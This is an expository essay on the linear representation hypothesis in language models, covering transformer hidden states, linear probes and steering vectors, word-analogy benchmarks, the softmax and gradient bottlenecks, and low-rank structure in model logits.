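# Linear representations in language models: what affine maps of hidden states can and cannot tell us

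## What is a hidden state, and what does it mean to read it linearly?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The network represents the text as vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. A hidden state is the vector at one position in the text after a given stage of processing. It has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, and none of them is labelled, so interpreting a hidden state starts with a guess about how the numbers are organised. A popular guess is that concepts correspond to directions in the space of hidden states. On this view, text becomes more French along one direction and more cheerful along another, and a weighted sum of a state's entries measures how far it lies along a given direction.

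The last step of a language model multiplies the final hidden state by a fixed matrix to get a score for each possible next token. This step is linear by design. The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that the concepts a model works with also lie along directions in its hidden states, including those in the middle of the network, even though nobody designed them to. This may be true of some concepts and not others, so it has to be tested for each one.

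### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains the design using the prompt "So long and thanks for", which a good model should continue with "all".

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose each of the five words here is one token. The model has a table of learned numbers, the embedding matrix, with one vector for every token in the vocabulary. It looks up the five vectors and combines each with information about the token's position. In the original transformer, each vector had 512 entries. At this point, the vector for "for" would be the same in any other sentence with "for" in fifth place.

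Context enters through attention. At the position of "for", the model multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The other positions have their own keys and values. The model compares the query at "for" with the key at each of the five positions, which gives five scores, and the softmax function turns these into positive weights that add up to one. The model then multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds the results, and uses one more matrix to bring the sum back to 512 entries. Several of these attention heads run in parallel (eight in the original model). A feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer one (2,048 entries in the original), replaces negative entries with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to 512.

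The model adds each of these outputs to the existing vector instead of replacing it. After one block, the hidden state at "for" is the original embedding plus an attention output plus a feed-forward output, and the next block adds two more terms. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream, now its common name. Models have from 12 to 96 or more blocks. With 12 blocks, the five-word prompt produces sixty hidden states, in addition to the five initial embeddings. The next-token scores after "for" come from only one of the sixty, the last state at the last position. The model multiplies that state by the output matrix to get the scores, and a softmax turns them into probabilities.

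A hidden state soon holds much more than the identity of its own token. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", which could continue with "was too tired" or "was too wide". A left-to-right model has no access to later words, so its hidden states at "it" are the same for both endings. They may well carry information about both the chicken and the road.

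### Arrows on graph paper

A hidden state with only two entries can be drawn as a point on graph paper or, equivalently, as an arrow from the origin to that point.

To compute the dot product of two vectors, one multiplies their matching entries and adds the results. The dot product of (5, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) is 3. Because (0.6, 0.8) has length one, its dot product with another vector measures how far that vector extends along it, like the length of a shadow. The state (5, 5) extends further and gives 7, while (−4, 3) lies at right angles and gives 0. A direction is a vector without regard to its length, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same direction as (0.6, 0.8). Course notes from Northeastern University state the linear representation hypothesis using dot products, with the strength of a concept equal to the dot product of the hidden state and the concept's direction. This reading discards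 any part of the state at right angles to the direction, so (1, 3) also gives 3, as does every other point on the line through (5, 0) and (1, 3).

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying a vector by it means taking the vector's dot product with each row. Multiplying a hidden state by the output matrix for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens therefore gives 32,000 readings of that state at once. Multiplication by a matrix is a linear map, so mapping the sum of two vectors gives the same result as mapping each and adding the results, and doubling the input doubles the output. On graph paper, a linear map can stretch, turn, slant or flatten the grid, but it never bends straight lines or moves the origin. An affine map is a linear map followed by a fixed shift, so h becomes Ah + b, where A is a matrix and b is a fixed vector. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is an affine map in one dimension,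 which multiplies by 1.8 and then adds 32. Zero maps to 32, but a gap of 10 degrees Celsius is always a gap of 18 degrees Fahrenheit, because the 32 cancels when one temperature is subtracted from another.

A subspace is the set of all points you can reach from the origin by scaling and adding a chosen set of arrows. One arrow gives a line through the origin. Two arrows that don't lie along the same line give a plane, which fills a two-dimensional space but covers only two of the dimensions in a 512-dimensional one. According to Elhage and colleagues, a single attention head often works with a subspace of only 64 or 128 dimensions.

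Reading a hidden state linearly means computing a weighted sum of its entries, perhaps with a constant added. A linear probe does this with weights that researchers fit to examples. For instance, they might collect hidden states from French and English text and look for weights that give positive numbers for French and negative ones for English. If each hidden state had only two entries, this would amount to drawing a straight line between two clouds of points. A linear probe can fail even when the hidden states contain the information. If the French points sat in a clump and the English ones formed a ring around it, no straight line would separate them, even though their distance from the centre would.

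Researchers add a steering vector to the hidden states while the model runs to try to alter the output. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) illustrates probes and steering vectors with the same concept. A probe reads from the hidden state the probability that the output will be in French, and adding an English-to-French vector to the state switches the language.

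Success with a probe does not guarantee success with steering, and there is a philosophical reason to distinguish the two. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, holds that carrying information about something is not enough for a state to represent it. The system must also be able to use that information in its behaviour. If a map of Toronto can only be used to soak up spilled milk, it still carries information about the streets, but nobody can use that information to navigate.

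### Where the network bends

Most of the arithmetic in a transformer is matrix multiplication, but the network as a whole is not close to linear. The feed-forward layer replaces negative numbers with zero, which breaks the rule for sums: 1 and −1 add up to 0, but after the replacement they become 1 and 0, which add up to 1. Attention is also non-linear, because the weights in its weighted sum depend on the vectors being summed. Before each attention and feed-forward layer, most models apply layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. This turns both (3, 1) and (6, 2) into (1, −1), whereas a linear map would produce twice the output for (6, 2) as for (3, 1).

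Elhage and colleagues wrote that the residual stream has a "deeply linear structure", and many people have since taken this as a justification for linear methods. They meant that each layer adds its output to a common sum. They also worked mostly with toy models that had attention but no feed-forward layers, and they set layer normalisation aside. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a technical note, objects that this addition is of very little help in analysing a network. Suppose somebody adds a vector v to the hidden state after block 5 of 12. Blocks 6 to 12 then receive different inputs, so their outputs change too, in ways that depend on everything else in the state. The final state therefore doesn't change just by v, or by some simple function of v, as it would if the network were linear in the useful sense. The note adds that such a sum is nothing special, because one can write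 any layered network as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with weight one on the latest layer and zero on the rest.

The objection seems right. It doesn't count against the hypothesis itself, because training may still have produced a network in which added vectors have tidy effects, and even according to the note they often do, to some extent. But the architecture doesn't guarantee this, so experiments have to show whether probes and steering vectors work.

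### From word arithmetic to a hypothesis

The idea that meaning might be linear predates the transformer. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) studied a recurrent network, an earlier kind of language model that reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary. Theirs was trained on 320 million words of broadcast news and held one fixed vector for each word. When they took the vector for "king", subtracted "man" and added "woman", the result was very close to the vector for "queen". The difference between the vectors for a male word and its female counterpart seemed to be roughly the same for every pair. The same arithmetic also solved 39.6% of 8,000 grammatical puzzles of the form "see is to saw as return is to what?", although nobody had taught the network any grammar. Guessing would have solved a small fraction of one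 percent.

A year later, *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) reported a much higher score, 75.0% on a set of 19,544 analogies, using vectors of 300 entries and a corpus of 42 billion tokens. It built the vectors from counts of how often words occur near one another. The linearity was partly deliberate. "Solid" occurs near "ice" about nine times as often as near "steam", and *GloVe* derived its training objective from the requirement that differences between word vectors should capture such ratios. Linear structure is therefore less surprising in GloVe than in the recurrent network, which was not designed to produce it.

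The 75% did not survive a broader test. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, pointed out that the standard test covered few kinds of relation, and that more than half of its questions about meaning concerned a single one, that between a country and its capital. They put together the Bigger Analogy Test Set, or BATS, with 99,200 questions spread evenly over 40 relations. GloVe vectors that they had trained themselves scored 80.4% on the old test and 28.5% on BATS. (This is a fairer comparison than the more usual one with the published 75%, which belongs to a different set of vectors.)

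Accuracy varied widely around the average. It was fairly high for inflections, such as "student" to "students", but low for synonyms, part-whole relations and, unexpectedly, word formation such as "able" to "unable". With another set of vectors, which Gladkova and colleagues computed from word counts, accuracy on capitals reached at most 79%. Accuracy on the relation between an animal and its shelter, such as "fox" to "den", was zero at every setting.

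The missing relations may still have been present in the vectors, because a single pair of words is a noisy guide to a relation. "Queen" is also the name of a band, so its vector differs from that of "king" in more than gender. In *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) averaged the offset over many pairs instead, which raised the best GloVe score on BATS from 28.1% to 34.4%. A method that also used a trained classifier to check whether a candidate belonged to the right class of words reached 47.7% with a different type of vector.

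Drozd and colleagues also report a less favorable result from Tal Linzen. The usual procedure forbids the three words of the question as answers, and without that rule accuracy falls to zero. So the arithmetic does not usually get all the way from "king" to "queen". The result is nearest to one of the words in the question, and the test picks the right answer only because it excludes those words. The old analogy scores were too high in one respect and too low in another, so they are poor evidence for or against linear structure in general.

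Hidden states in a transformer are a harder case than word vectors, since they change with context and from layer to layer. The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" caught on in reference to these states. For *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Lee, Canby and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers that used the phrase and found 612 by December 2025. Three of these, from 1976, 2001 and 2007, used it in unrelated senses. The rest were 2 papers from 2022, 11 from 2023, 149 from 2024 and 447 from 2025. Lee and colleagues trace the surge to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Elhage and others, which stated that neural networks represent features of their input as directions.

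These counts measure the popularity of a phrase. A large share of the papers that Lee and colleagues sorted assume the hypothesis to justify a linear tool and do not test it. Its meaning has also drifted, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes it as "not one hypothesis but a family". The confusion between what is built in and what is conjectured also persists. Lee and colleagues warn that the best-known mathematical results apply only to the final layer, just before the output matrix, and cannot justify claims about the middle layers.

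## How does the output matrix turn a hidden state into next-token probabilities, and what does it rule out?

Write W for the output matrix and h for the final hidden state. The scores for the next token, called logits, are then the entries of Wh, and each token's logit is the dot product of h with that token's row of W. The softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total. For a token i with row wᵢ, this gives

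P(i) = exp(wᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

### Three tokens in two dimensions

Suppose hidden states have two entries and the vocabulary has three tokens, whose rows in the output matrix are (1, 0) for "king", (0, 1) for "queen" and (−1, −1) for "table". The hidden state (1, 2) gives the logits 1, 2 and −3. Their exponentials are about 2.72, 7.39 and 0.05, which add up to 10.16. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.27 for "king", 0.73 for "queen" and 0.005 for "table".

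To compare "queen" with "king", divide one probability by the other. Both have the same denominator, which cancels, and the logarithm of what remains is the difference between the two logits. This logarithm is the log-odds of the two tokens:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = (w_queen − w_king) · h.

The right-hand side is the dot product of h with a fixed vector, here (−1, 1). The same derivation works for any two tokens, so log-odds are exactly linear in the final hidden state. Probabilities are not, as one can see by moving h twice by the same step, (−0.5, 0.5):

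| Hidden state | Logits of king, queen, table | Log-odds of queen to king | P(king) | P(queen) | P(table) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1, 2, −3 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.005 |
| (0.5, 2.5) | 0.5, 2.5, −3 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.004 |
| (0, 3) | 0, 3, −3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.002 |

Each step adds exactly 1 to the log-odds of "queen" to "king". The probability of "queen" rises by 0.15 the first time and by 0.07 the second, and further steps would add less each time, since a probability cannot exceed 1. A step in the direction (1, 1), at right angles to (−1, 1), would leave the log-odds of "queen" to "king" unchanged and make "table" even less likely.

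The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all three logits multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. For the same reason, adding the same vector to every row of W leaves all probabilities unchanged.

In most transformers, the h in these formulas is the hidden state after a final normalisation, so the logits are not linear in the unnormalised state. The normalisation is still close to linear for small changes to that state, because its divisor hardly changes. People often multiply hidden states from earlier layers by W too, but these formulas do not cover those states.

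### The softmax bottleneck

Real vocabularies have many more tokens than hidden states have entries. If a model's hidden state has 4,096 entries and its vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, the output matrix computes 49,152 logits from only 4,096 numbers, so no hidden state can produce most combinations of logits. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) derives the consequences for next-token distributions.

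The logits for a set of contexts, such as the beginnings of sentences, form a table with one row per context and one column per token. The table's rank is the smallest number of vectors that can be scaled and added to make every row. If the hidden state h has D entries, the logits for a context are the first entry of h times the first column of W, plus the second entry times the second column, and so on up to D. The columns of W are the same for every context, so these D vectors are enough to make every row, and the table's rank is at most D.

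A token's log-probability is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, which varies between contexts but is the same for every token within one context. Each context's row of log-probabilities is therefore its row of logits minus a multiple of the row (1, 1, …, 1). Every row of logits is a combination of the same D rows, so every row of log-probabilities is a combination of those D rows and the row of ones, and the table of log-probabilities has rank at most D + 1.

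If the table of a language's true next-token log-probabilities has a rank higher than D + 1, no model with a hidden state of size D can match those probabilities in every context. This limit, called the softmax bottleneck, holds however powerful the model's earlier layers are.

The three-token vocabulary has no such constraint, because two numbers are enough to produce any mix of three positive probabilities. If we add a fourth token, "lamp", with the row (0, 0), its logit is always 0. The other three logits always add up to 0, because their rows do, so the logit of "lamp" is always their average. "Lamp" can tie with them when h is zero, but it can never be the single most likely token. A different row for "lamp" would create a different constraint, and no choice of rows would remove every constraint.

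How much this matters depends on the rank of natural language, which nobody can measure directly because the true probabilities are unknown. Yang and colleagues conjectured that it is far higher than the few hundred dimensions that hidden states usually had at the time, and possibly as high as the vocabulary size. They argued that predictions are very sensitive to context. For example, "north" often precedes "korea" in news about international politics, but seldom in a textbook on American domestic history. They also argued that if the rank were low, a few hundred basic patterns would generate every next-token distribution, and linguists know of no such patterns. This second argument is weak because the patterns need not be ones a linguist would recognise.

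Their experiments are stronger evidence. They built a "mixture of softmaxes", which computes several next-token distributions from different vectors and averages the probabilities. The logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms, so the proof above no longer applies. On the Penn Treebank, a small standard corpus, the mixture lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. The trained mixtures also had much higher rank than ordinary models, but it is harder to establish that the higher rank caused the improvement. *on'ona* (2026) constructs a case with D = 1 in which a mixture of two softmaxes reaches rank 3, while a single softmax can reach only 2. It leaves open whether rank explains the gains of its own trained models.

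### What a small hidden state can still express

The bottleneck is less restrictive than it may sound. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that with D of at least 2, a model can give the most likely next token its correct probability, to any desired precision, for a vocabulary of any size. Their proof places the rows of W at different points on a circle around the origin. To favour a token, point h in the direction of its row. When h has length zero, all V tokens in the vocabulary have probability 1/V, and as h gets longer, the probability of the chosen token approaches 1. Somewhere in between it takes the correct value. ("Lamp" could not win because its row sat in the middle of the others.)

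This construction shows what is possible but would make a poor design. With 50,000 tokens on a circle, neighbouring rows are so similar that h would need a length in the hundreds of millions to separate a token clearly from its neighbours. The construction also addresses the probability of only one token. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) gives a more practical result. It derives bounds under which even a random output matrix allows accurate probabilities for the top m tokens, for rather large m. The bottleneck should then mostly affect the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

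Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, looked for the effect of this limit in real data. The true probabilities are unknown, so Izzo counted how often each token followed a given context in the public training data of the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The counts covered about 84,000 contexts of varied length and frequency. Izzo then fit a table of logits of rank 2,560 directly to the counts, without a transformer, using a freely chosen vector for every context and every token. The rank matches the hidden state size of the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The fitted table came much closer to the counts than any of the trained models did, including the largest.

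Izzo's conclusion that the high-rank hypothesis fails on this sample seems too strong. The comparison uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Errors on very rare tokens barely affect this distance, but they can be large in a table of log-probabilities and may be what makes its rank high. The sample is also small compared with the roughly 300 billion predictions that a Pythia model makes during training, although, as Izzo notes, the sampled contexts occur about 254 billion times in the corpus. It is unknown whether a low-rank fit would work as well for many more contexts.

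Still, the rank limit cannot be the main reason the Pythia models missed the counts in this sample, because a table under the same limit did much better. The cause must lie in the earlier layers, in how training adjusts them, or both.

### A bottleneck for gradients

During training, gradients pass back through the output matrix to the earlier layers. After each prediction, the training procedure computes how much the loss would grow if each logit went up slightly. For the softmax, this gradient is each token's predicted probability, with 1 subtracted for the token that actually came next. Backpropagation then multiplies each token's number by its row in W and adds the results, which turns the V numbers into a gradient for the D entries of h. Any part of the logit gradient at right angles to all the columns of W contributes nothing to the gradient for h.

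In the four-token example, let h be (1, 2) and suppose the next token is "lamp", to which the model gave a probability of 0.09. The logit gradient is about 0.24 for "king", 0.66 for "queen", 0.004 for "table" and −0.91 for "lamp". Because the row for "lamp" is (0, 0), the −0.91 contributes nothing to the gradient for h. The earlier layers therefore receive a signal to make "king" and "queen" less likely, but no direct signal to make "lamp" more likely. In total, the part of the logit gradient that doesn't affect the gradient for h has 91% of the full gradient's length.

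Godey and Artzi found that GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 models lose 95 to 99% of the gradient's length, or norm. The lost and surviving parts are at right angles, so their lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem, and the surviving part still has 14 to 31% of the original length, not 1 to 5%. This agrees with the cosine similarity they measured between the original gradient and the surviving part, which was mostly 0.1 to 0.3. They also prove that the change one small training step can make to the logit table has rank at most 2D, while the ideal change would usually have a rank close to the vocabulary size.

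To find out whether the loss slows learning, they trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens of web text. All had the same six transformer layers and a hidden state of 4,096 entries, but each model's output matrix was the product of two thinner matrices that limited its rank. This limit doubled from one model to the next, from 32 to 4,096. The model with rank 4,096 reached the final loss of the model with rank 32 after only 700 million tokens, 16 times as fast.

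That factor compares the two extremes, and most of the benefit came from increasing the rank when it was low. Average accuracy on a set of standard benchmarks rose from 42.0% at rank 32 to 49.1% at rank 256, then to 50.5% at rank 2,048 and 50.8% at rank 4,096.

A second experiment used an artificial language called SpamLang, in which every text is one symbol repeated. The circle construction shows that a transformer can easily express this rule. Godey and Artzi trained a model with a hidden state of 576 entries on 41 million tokens of SpamLang, with vocabularies of 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. Learning became harder as the vocabulary grew, and with the largest one the model failed to learn the rule properly at any learning rate they tried. They attribute this to the gradient bottleneck, since even in the largest vocabulary each symbol appeared about 300 times on average.

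Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, accepts the geometry but disputes the conclusion. Lowering the rank of the output matrix restricts both the gradient and the predictions a model can express, so the comparison of eight models mixes two effects. Murugan separated them in a model with 2.26 million parameters. Halving the rank of the output matrix raised the loss by 0.180. Halving the rank only for the gradient sent back to the earlier layers, while keeping the full matrix for predictions, raised the loss by 0.059, about a third as much. This model is almost a thousand times smaller than Godey and Artzi's, and the proportions may well differ at their scale.

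The part of the gradient that never reaches h still trains W. In the example, it moves the row for "lamp" from (0, 0) towards (1, 2), so the next time "lamp" occurs, some of its gradient will reach the earlier layers. When Murugan removed this part from the updates to W in an even smaller model, the loss rose from 2.26 to 2.89, a bigger increase than from any other change to that model.

A simpler explanation for the SpamLang result is that the model saw too few separate texts. Each text contains 64 copies of one symbol, so 300 occurrences of a symbol come from only about five texts. Murugan tested a related task in which a model had to learn a fixed, arbitrary partner for every symbol. Accuracy was 100% with 128 texts of length 1 per symbol, but 27% with two texts of length 64, which contain the same number of tokens. This removes most of SpamLang's value as evidence for the bottleneck.

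*Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) provides some newer evidence on the other side. Its models have a second output step that can copy a token from an earlier position in the text, which gives the gradient a route back to the earlier layers that bypasses W. At 1.7 billion parameters, these models reached the final loss of ordinary ones 1.25 times as fast with full attention, and twice as fast when attention covered only the last 256 tokens. Predictions improved even for tokens that the model did not copy. Godey and Artzi attribute the gains mainly to the extra route for the gradient. But about 60% of the tokens in their training text had appeared earlier in the same context, so a built-in way of copying would probably help anyway.

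All sides agree that the output matrix severely compresses the gradient. Nobody has yet measured how much this harms a large model with a standard design, but the small gap between ranks 2,048 and 4,096 suggests that the effect is far below a factor of 16.

### From one token to whole continuations

The limit of D applies to predictions of a single token, and it is strict enough that one can infer the size of a model's hidden state from its output scores. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, asked whether something similar holds for longer text. They defined an extended logit matrix, with a row for each "history", such as a prompt, and a block of columns for each "future", a piece of text that might follow. The entries in a row's block are the model's logits for the next token after the history followed by the future,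 minus their average. A full row therefore describes how the model would continue from one history after each of these futures.

The extended matrix can have a high rank even when the matrix of single-token logits has a low rank. Suppose D = 1, so that the logits in every context are a multiple of one fixed list. The multiple can depend on the context in any way. Let it be 1 if the history and the future are the same text and 0 otherwise. With n histories and the same n texts as futures, the extended matrix then has rank n, although D is still 1.

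Golowich and colleagues computed parts of the matrix for several open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, including Mamba, which is not a transformer. They used up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, mostly from Wikipedia, and usually kept the 50 most likely tokens for each future. Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 pieces, and its singular values measure the sizes of these pieces, from largest to smallest. In these matrices the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α usually a little above 0.5 (0.536 for OLMo-7b).

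If α is above one half, a fixed number of pieces approximates the matrix to any given accuracy, no matter how many histories and futures one adds, whereas below one half the number of pieces has to grow in proportion to the matrix. An untrained copy of OLMo-1b had an α of about 0.374, below this threshold. During training, the error of a low-rank approximation fell sharply early on and then rose slowly. Models therefore acquire low rank in training, but why they do so is an open question.

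The measured exponents are close to the threshold. With α at 0.536, the error for a very large matrix falls in proportion to r^(−0.036), where r is the number of pieces, so halving the error would take roughly 200 million times as many pieces. Golowich and colleagues also mention that the fitted α tends to drop slightly as the matrix grows. Their expectation that a fixed rank would suffice for all plausible text is an extrapolation and could be wrong.

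A more direct test supports a practical version of the claim. For each of 50 target prompts, researchers approximated its row of the matrix as a weighted sum of the rows for 40,000 other prompts. They then generated 15 tokens without giving OLMo-1b the target again. At each step, they ran the model on each of the 40,000 prompts followed by the tokens generated so far, and combined the resulting logits using the same weights. The output was coherent and reflected details of the target prompt. Its probabilities were closer to the model's normal ones than those the model produced from the last five tokens alone. Weights fitted only to the first token gave a good first token, but the text soon went off track.

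Golowich and colleagues prove that the extended logit matrix has exact rank at most d if and only if an input-switched affine network with a state of d numbers can produce the same text distribution. This recurrent network, introduced in 2017, multiplies its state x by a matrix and applies a softmax to get next-token probabilities. After each token z, it replaces x by A_z x + b_z, where the matrix A_z and vector b_z are specific to that token. In the version used for the theorem, the map may also depend on the position in the text, and an extra entry of x that always equals 1 replaces b_z. Apart from the softmax, the network's only non-linearity is that the map depends on the token.

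Reading a given future applies a fixed series of affine maps to x, and these compose into a single affine map. The logits after each possible future are therefore a fixed affine function of the d numbers in x. Conversely, if the matrix has rank d, then d numbers can summarise each history's row. Adding a token to a history gives a row whose entries already appear in the old row, under the futures that begin with that token, so the new summary is a linear function of the old one.

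Trained models have low rank only approximately, and Golowich and colleagues leave open how far the theorem extends to them. The equivalence also covers only the output probabilities, so a transformer could match an input-switched affine network's predictions exactly while computing them through hidden states that do not resemble x.

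## What does the linear representation hypothesis claim?

A "linear" representation of a concept in a model can mean at least four things. In the table below, h is a hidden state, the other bold letters are fixed vectors, and c, t and the z's are numbers. The examples use the concept of English versus French.

| Meaning | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | h(French) − h(English) ≈ **v** for every matched pair | Translating a text into French always shifts its hidden state by about the same vector |
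| Readout | **p** · h + c gives the strength or log-odds of the concept | A weighted sum of the state's entries tells you how likely the text is to be French |
| Steering | replacing h by h + t**v** changes this concept and no other | Adding a vector makes the model write in French about the same subject |
| Sum | h = **b** + z₁**a**₁ + z₂**a**₂ + … | The state contains a "French" vector, scaled by its strength, plus vectors for everything else |

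Park and colleagues distinguish displacement, readout and steering, but use other names for them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used the sum as their definition of a linear representation.

A concept can be linear in one of these senses but not in another. For example, the hidden states of all French texts could lie on one side of a flat boundary and those of all English texts on the other, but otherwise be scattered at random. A linear readout would then identify the language perfectly, but the displacement from a text to its translation would differ from pair to pair.

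Because every vector is a sum of other vectors, the sum is a meaningful claim only with extra conditions, namely that the **a**'s stay the same from text to text, each z tracks a definite concept, and only a few z's are non-zero at once. Addition also ignores order. If a state were the sum of one vector each for "dog", "bites" and "man", it would be the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) calls this picture a "bag of features" and raises the question of whether models have a richer structure. A sum could still distinguish the two sentences if the model had separate vectors for a dog that bites and a dog that gets bitten, but the model would then need many more vectors.

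Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) revised the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which had mixed linearity with the separate idea that each concept has a single direction. The revised definition requires only that concepts combine by vector addition and that a concept gets stronger as its vector gets longer. A concept that needs a plane could therefore still count as linear.

### Concepts as pairs of words

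Park and colleagues define a concept as something one can change in isolation, and specify it by pairs of words that differ only in that concept. For male versus female, the pairs include "man" and "woman", and "king" and "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely whatever the value of the other. Gender and English-versus-French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-versus-French and English-versus-Russian are not separable, because a word can't be both French and Russian.

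Suppose that for every pair, the female word's row in the output matrix minus the male word's row is a positive multiple of one vector **g**, so that w_queen − w_king = α**g**, where α may differ between pairs. The measurement theorem then follows from the formula for log-odds:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = α **g** · h.

We can therefore use the same vector **g** to read gender from the hidden state for every pair of words. This is exact only if the differences between rows are parallel, so one has to test whether they are. A trained probe may differ from **g**. If the French texts in its training data were mostly about men, signs of French could push the probe's output toward male, whereas **g** depends only on the word pairs.

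The intervention theorem starts from pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The final hidden states of such a pair should differ in what they imply about gender and agree about every concept separable from it. Park and colleagues prove that if the difference between the two states is always a positive multiple of one vector **v**, then **v** has a positive dot product with **g** and a zero dot product with the readout vector of every separable concept. Adding t**v** to h therefore raises the log-odds of "queen" to "king" in proportion to t and leaves the log-odds of "roi" to "king" unchanged.

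The vectors **v** and **g** can point in different directions. Let the rows be (0, 0) for "king", (1, 0) for "queen", (1, 1) for "roi" and (2, 1) for "reine". The readout vector is (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for French. A steering vector for gender must be at right angles to (1, 1), so (1, −1) works.

| Hidden state | Logits of king, queen, roi, reine | Log-odds of queen to king | P(French word) |
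|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 0, 0, −1, −1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| after adding (1, −1) | 0, 1, −1, 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| after adding (1, 0) | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

Adding the readout vector (1, 0) has the intended effect on gender, but it also makes a French word much more likely. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* warns against confusing probe weights with steering vectors. A computer stores both as lists of numbers, but they are different mathematical objects. Park and colleagues convert one into the other with an inner product under which separable concepts are perpendicular.

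They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, using 27 concepts, 22 of them from BATS. For 26 concepts, the difference between the rows of a word pair lined up with the average difference for the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. A French-to-Spanish vector computed only from word pairs also separated the hidden states of French and Spanish Wikipedia passages. When they added a large enough multiple of the gender vector to the state after "Long live the", the most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen", followed by "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women".

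The steering result is the least surprising of these. Once the rows are roughly parallel, the algebra of the output step ensures that a suitable vector will work, so the experiment mainly tests whether Park and colleagues estimated that vector well.

Both theorems start from the softmax formula, so they cover only the final hidden state. Lee and colleagues point out that in experiments, the clearest linear structure tends to appear in the middle layers, where these theorems don't apply. They also note that many concepts have no natural opposite. For example, it is hard to think of a word that differs from "Golden Gate Bridge" only in not being about the bridge. The sum can include such a concept even though word pairs can't represent it.

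### Some features or all of them?

Versions of the hypothesis also differ in how many of the features a network uses they claim are directions. A feature here is roughly any property or intermediate result that the network represents. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak version, in which "some or many" features are directions, from a strong version, in which "all (or the vast majority of)" features are.

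Smith argues that finding many linear features is not strong evidence for the strong version of the hypothesis. I would add that if we treat the features found so far as a sample, it is skewed, because researchers have mostly looked with linear tools, which are good at finding linear features.

A network may also have knowledge that no vector represents. Smith calls this tacit representation, an idea taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program might always move its knights legally because many of its parts jointly produce that behaviour, even though no internal state represents the rule. Even if the strong version is true, it could be of limited help, because a direction might count how many times the network has repeated some internal step. Such a direction would be linear but hard to interpret from the text alone.

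According to Lee and colleagues, known counterexamples, such as a circular arrangement of the days of the week, refute the strong version. They are right if the strong version covers "all" features, as they define it. A few exceptions don't refute Smith's version, which covers only the "vast majority" of features. Nobody knows how to count a network's features, so nobody can say what share the exceptions make up.

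The weak version is hard to refute for a different reason. Because it covers only "some" features, one linear feature is enough to make it true, and failing to find a linear representation of another doesn't refute it. It also predicts nothing about the next feature or model. In a later comment, *Aren't the MLPs in a transformer straightforward examples of this?*, Smith explained that calling the weak version well supported meant roughly that one can often find uncontroversial examples of linear directions. That seems a fair description of the evidence, but it gives little reason to expect a probe for a new concept to work.

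### A version that can fail

Lee and colleagues propose to replace the general hypothesis with many specific ones. Each names a model, a location in it (such as a layer), a feature, a distribution of texts and a tolerance ε. The feature is linearly represented there if some matrix A and vector **b** satisfy

average of loss(A h(x) + **b**, y(x)) ≤ ε,

where x is a text from the distribution, y(x) is the true value of the feature, and the loss measures the error. One such claim might be that after layer 16 of LLaMA-2 7B, an affine probe can tell French from English Wikipedia passages with at most 2% errors. If the best possible probe makes 10% errors, the claim is false.

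We need to describe the feature carefully, because one word, such as "gender", can refer to several features. Park and colleagues studied gender in pairs such as "king" and "queen". Researchers at Anthropic studied gender bias in sentences such as "I asked the nurse a question". We can infer little about one of these features from a result about the other.

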